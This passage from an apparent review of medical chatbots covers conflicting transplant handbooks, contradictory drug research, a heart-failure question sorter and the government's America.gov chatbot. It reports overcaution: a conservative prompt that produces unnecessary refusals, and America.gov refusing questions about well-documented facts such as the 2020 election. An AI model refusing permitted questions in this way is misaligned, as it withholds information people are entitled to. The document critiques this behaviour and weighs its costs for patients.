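These shares are approximate and add up to only about 95%. The paper also reports 5.7 million pairs, including those where a handbook had no answer, but its design allows fewer than 1.9 million. A follow-up, *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education* (2026), reports 1.77 million.

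By design, most pairs also come from general questions that the model answered from every handbook, so a kidney handbook might be paired with a heart handbook, even though patients recovering from different operations may need different advice. Comparing handbooks for the same organ is fairer. When two of these both addressed a question, their answers differed in a clinically meaningful way 14% of the time for liver transplants and 19% for pancreas transplants, with rates for the other organs in between.

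The true rates may be somewhat lower. Two people checked a sample that included 40 pairs the model had called divergent, and both considered eight of those merely complementary.

Li and colleagues found more disagreement after they upgraded the retriever and the model, because the system retrieved relevant passages that the earlier version had missed. The share of questions with at least one divergent pair rose by an average of 15.9 percentage points, while the share of pairs that diverged fell slightly.

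A reliability score cannot settle these disagreements. The handbooks cover 16 of the 20 largest US transplant programmes, so most of them would probably get high publisher ratings. They are also the same type of document, so they would get the same evidence grade.

If two handbooks are each 95% reliable but give different waiting periods for travel, each answer has a 49% chance of being right, by the earlier calculation for two disagreeing sources. At 80% reliability, the chance would be 44%. Neither answer can have more than a 50% chance of being right when the sources are equally reliable, however high their reliability.

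When handbooks have equal scores, a reranker chooses the one whose wording best matches the question, so a patient could get a different waiting period by rephrasing the question. A small difference in scores would make the choice more consistent, but it would not show which period was safer for that patient.

There may not be a single right answer. *When Documents Disagree* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), an earlier study of the same handbooks, suggests that centres' advice differs partly because their patients do. Truth discovery would then lower a centre's reliability score for advice that suits its own patients, only because other centres outvoted it. The system needs a record of where the patient had the transplant so that it can use that centre's handbook. Without one, it can give the range of answers, name the centres behind them and tell the patient to ask their own team.

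### Contradictory and outdated research

Medical evidence also changes over time. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *When Evidence Contradicts*, studied this with six standard questions, on topics such as dosage and side effects, about each of 1,476 medicines. They found research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025 for 1,074 of the medicines. Five open models answered each question from up to five abstracts, and the researchers compared the answers with the Australian medicines regulator's information for consumers.

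The abstracts were selected in three ways. The table shows the average word overlap between the models' answers and the official text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Abstracts | Average word overlap |
|---|---|
| Most similar to the question | 0.131 |
| Least contradictory | 0.118 |
| Most contradictory | 0.114 |

Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts reduced the overlap by 18.2%, but their published scores show a fall of about 13%. About three-quarters of that fall occurred even with the least contradictory abstracts, so contradiction cannot explain most of it. The overlap was less than 4% lower with the most contradictory set of abstracts than with the least contradictory set.

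Word overlap is also a poor test of accuracy, since "take with food" and "do not take with food" share most of their words. The experiment does not isolate the effect of outdated evidence either, because the formula for choosing the "most similar" abstracts also favoured newer ones. The models could reply "Insufficient evidence", but the results do not show how often they did.

The study is more useful as evidence that conflict is common. On a contradiction scale from 0 to 1, 29% of the abstracts scored at least 0.8 against the others retrieved for the same question. High scores were more common among recent abstracts, so preferring new research would not remove the conflicts. The scores may exaggerate the problem, however, because a program based each comparison on the two sentences that seemed most contradictory.

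### Sorting 109 questions about heart failure

An operator can also decide how cautious to be from the question alone. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, built such a system in Toronto. It is a first step towards an after-hours chatbot for patients who can message nurses only during working hours. The researchers dealt with source reliability in advance by using a single website that nurses already recommend to patients. They divided 109 questions into three groups:

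| Type | Number | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 66 | What tests diagnose heart failure? | Quotations from the website |
| Helpful deferral | 17 | What lifestyle changes can I make? | Advice to consult a professional, followed by quotations |
| Nonanswerable | 26 | What specific medications can I take? | A fixed refusal and advice to consult a professional |

GPT-3.5 Turbo sorts each question before the search begins. It identified all 26 nonanswerable questions but classified only 65% of the other 83 correctly, making about 29 errors. If the model labels a factual question "helpful deferral", the patient gets an unnecessary warning, but if it labels the question "nonanswerable", the patient gets no information. The prompt's instruction to be conservative makes unnecessary refusals more likely. The system can also replace a finished answer with a refusal if the answer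 fails a second check for adequacy.

The perfect score on nonanswerable questions is encouraging, but the test was small. A classifier that missed 5% of such questions would still identify all 26 about a quarter of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote the test questions and proposed the first labels, which two researchers then reviewed. Real patients' messages would probably be harder to sort. The study measured caution directly, but it judged the final answers by how closely they matched text from the website, which is only an indirect measure of clinical accuracy.

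The question about medications shows that a fixed refusal can be too cautious. A chatbot should not choose a patient's drugs, but it could name the main types that guidelines recommend for heart failure and tell the patient to discuss them with a doctor.

### A chatbot limited to official sources

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) reports both correct and incorrect answers to 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects. The test measured accuracy on questions chosen by Gounder, a doctor and CBS News medical correspondent, so it cannot give an error rate for ordinary use.

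A rule allowing only official sources would have excluded every private clinic in the stem cell study, along with the research institutions that supplied half the links. Official sources can also be wrong. Gounder notes that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary. One of them is the CDC, which has revised its page on vaccines and autism. A chatbot limited to government pages would have no independent medical source to compare with that page.

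Other authorities have rejected the CDC's position. Pain News Network's *New Autism Guidance on CDC Website Angers Health Experts* reports that leading autism organisations condemned the website changes, and that Senator Bill Cassidy called any claim that childhood vaccines cause autism "wrong" and "irresponsible". The Association of Health Care Journalists, in *Countering false and misleading claims about Tylenol and autism from the top*, tells reporters that federal health agencies are no longer reliable sources. In a January 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, only 44% of adults had at least some confidence in those agencies' recommendations on childhood vaccines.

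Official pages can still contradict the current government. On launch day, ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reported that the chatbot's answers conflicted with many of the president's claims. The chatbot soon stopped answering some political questions, including ones about past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reported that some users got answers while others got refusals.

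The change led to speculation that the administration had intervened. Whatever the cause, these refusals did not reflect a lack of evidence, since the result of the 2020 election is well documented. A high abstention rate therefore does not prove that a system is careful about evidence.

Official status is useful evidence of reliability, but it cannot safely replace checking what a source publishes on the subject. An agency can give reliable advice about burns and wrong advice about vaccines. Agreement between two agencies that answer to the same secretary is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent bodies. An operator could score each agency by subject and compare its advice with that of medical societies and other countries' health services.

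### What caution costs

Caution is well justified when a confident answer could lead someone to buy an unproven treatment or avoid a doctor. George Washington University, citing data from the research centre West Health-Gallup, reports that about 14 million Americans have skipped seeing a healthcare provider because of chatbot advice. The figure doesn't measure how many of them needed care, but even a small share would be many people.

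Refusing to answer can also do harm. KFF's *Health Information and Trust* reports that about a third of US adults turned to chatbots for health information in the past year. Most wanted quick advice, but one in five gave the cost of care or difficulty getting it as a major reason. AP's *What to know before asking an AI chatbot for health advice* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both say their health features are no substitute for professional care. That warning is accurate, but it is little help to someone who cannot get professional care.

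The confidence threshold for answering should therefore depend on what the user can do after a refusal. If the penalty for an error is 9 points, a 90% threshold suits a user who can ask a nurse instead. A user with no other adviser might lose 4 points by getting no answer, which lowers the threshold to 50%. A chatbot cannot always tell which situation a user is in, and some people with no doctor will not mention it.

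Human advice also contains errors. In the study of weight-loss surgery, 17.3% of experts' answers were incorrect, compared with 5.4% of chatbots'. The researchers classed 9.8% of the experts' answers as potentially harmful or misleading, compared with about 2.7% of the chatbots'. This was one study on one subject, so it does not show that chatbots give better medical advice in general. But it means that a system's error rate should be compared with that of the help its users would otherwise get, which may not come from a doctor.

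For many questions, the heart failure system's "helpful deferral" is a better model than a fixed refusal. A chatbot can give general information from a good source, explain what depends on the individual patient, and list symptoms that need urgent care. It can then decline only the part that requires a diagnosis or prescription. If it refuses completely, the user may turn to a web search, where a stem cell clinic could be among the first results.
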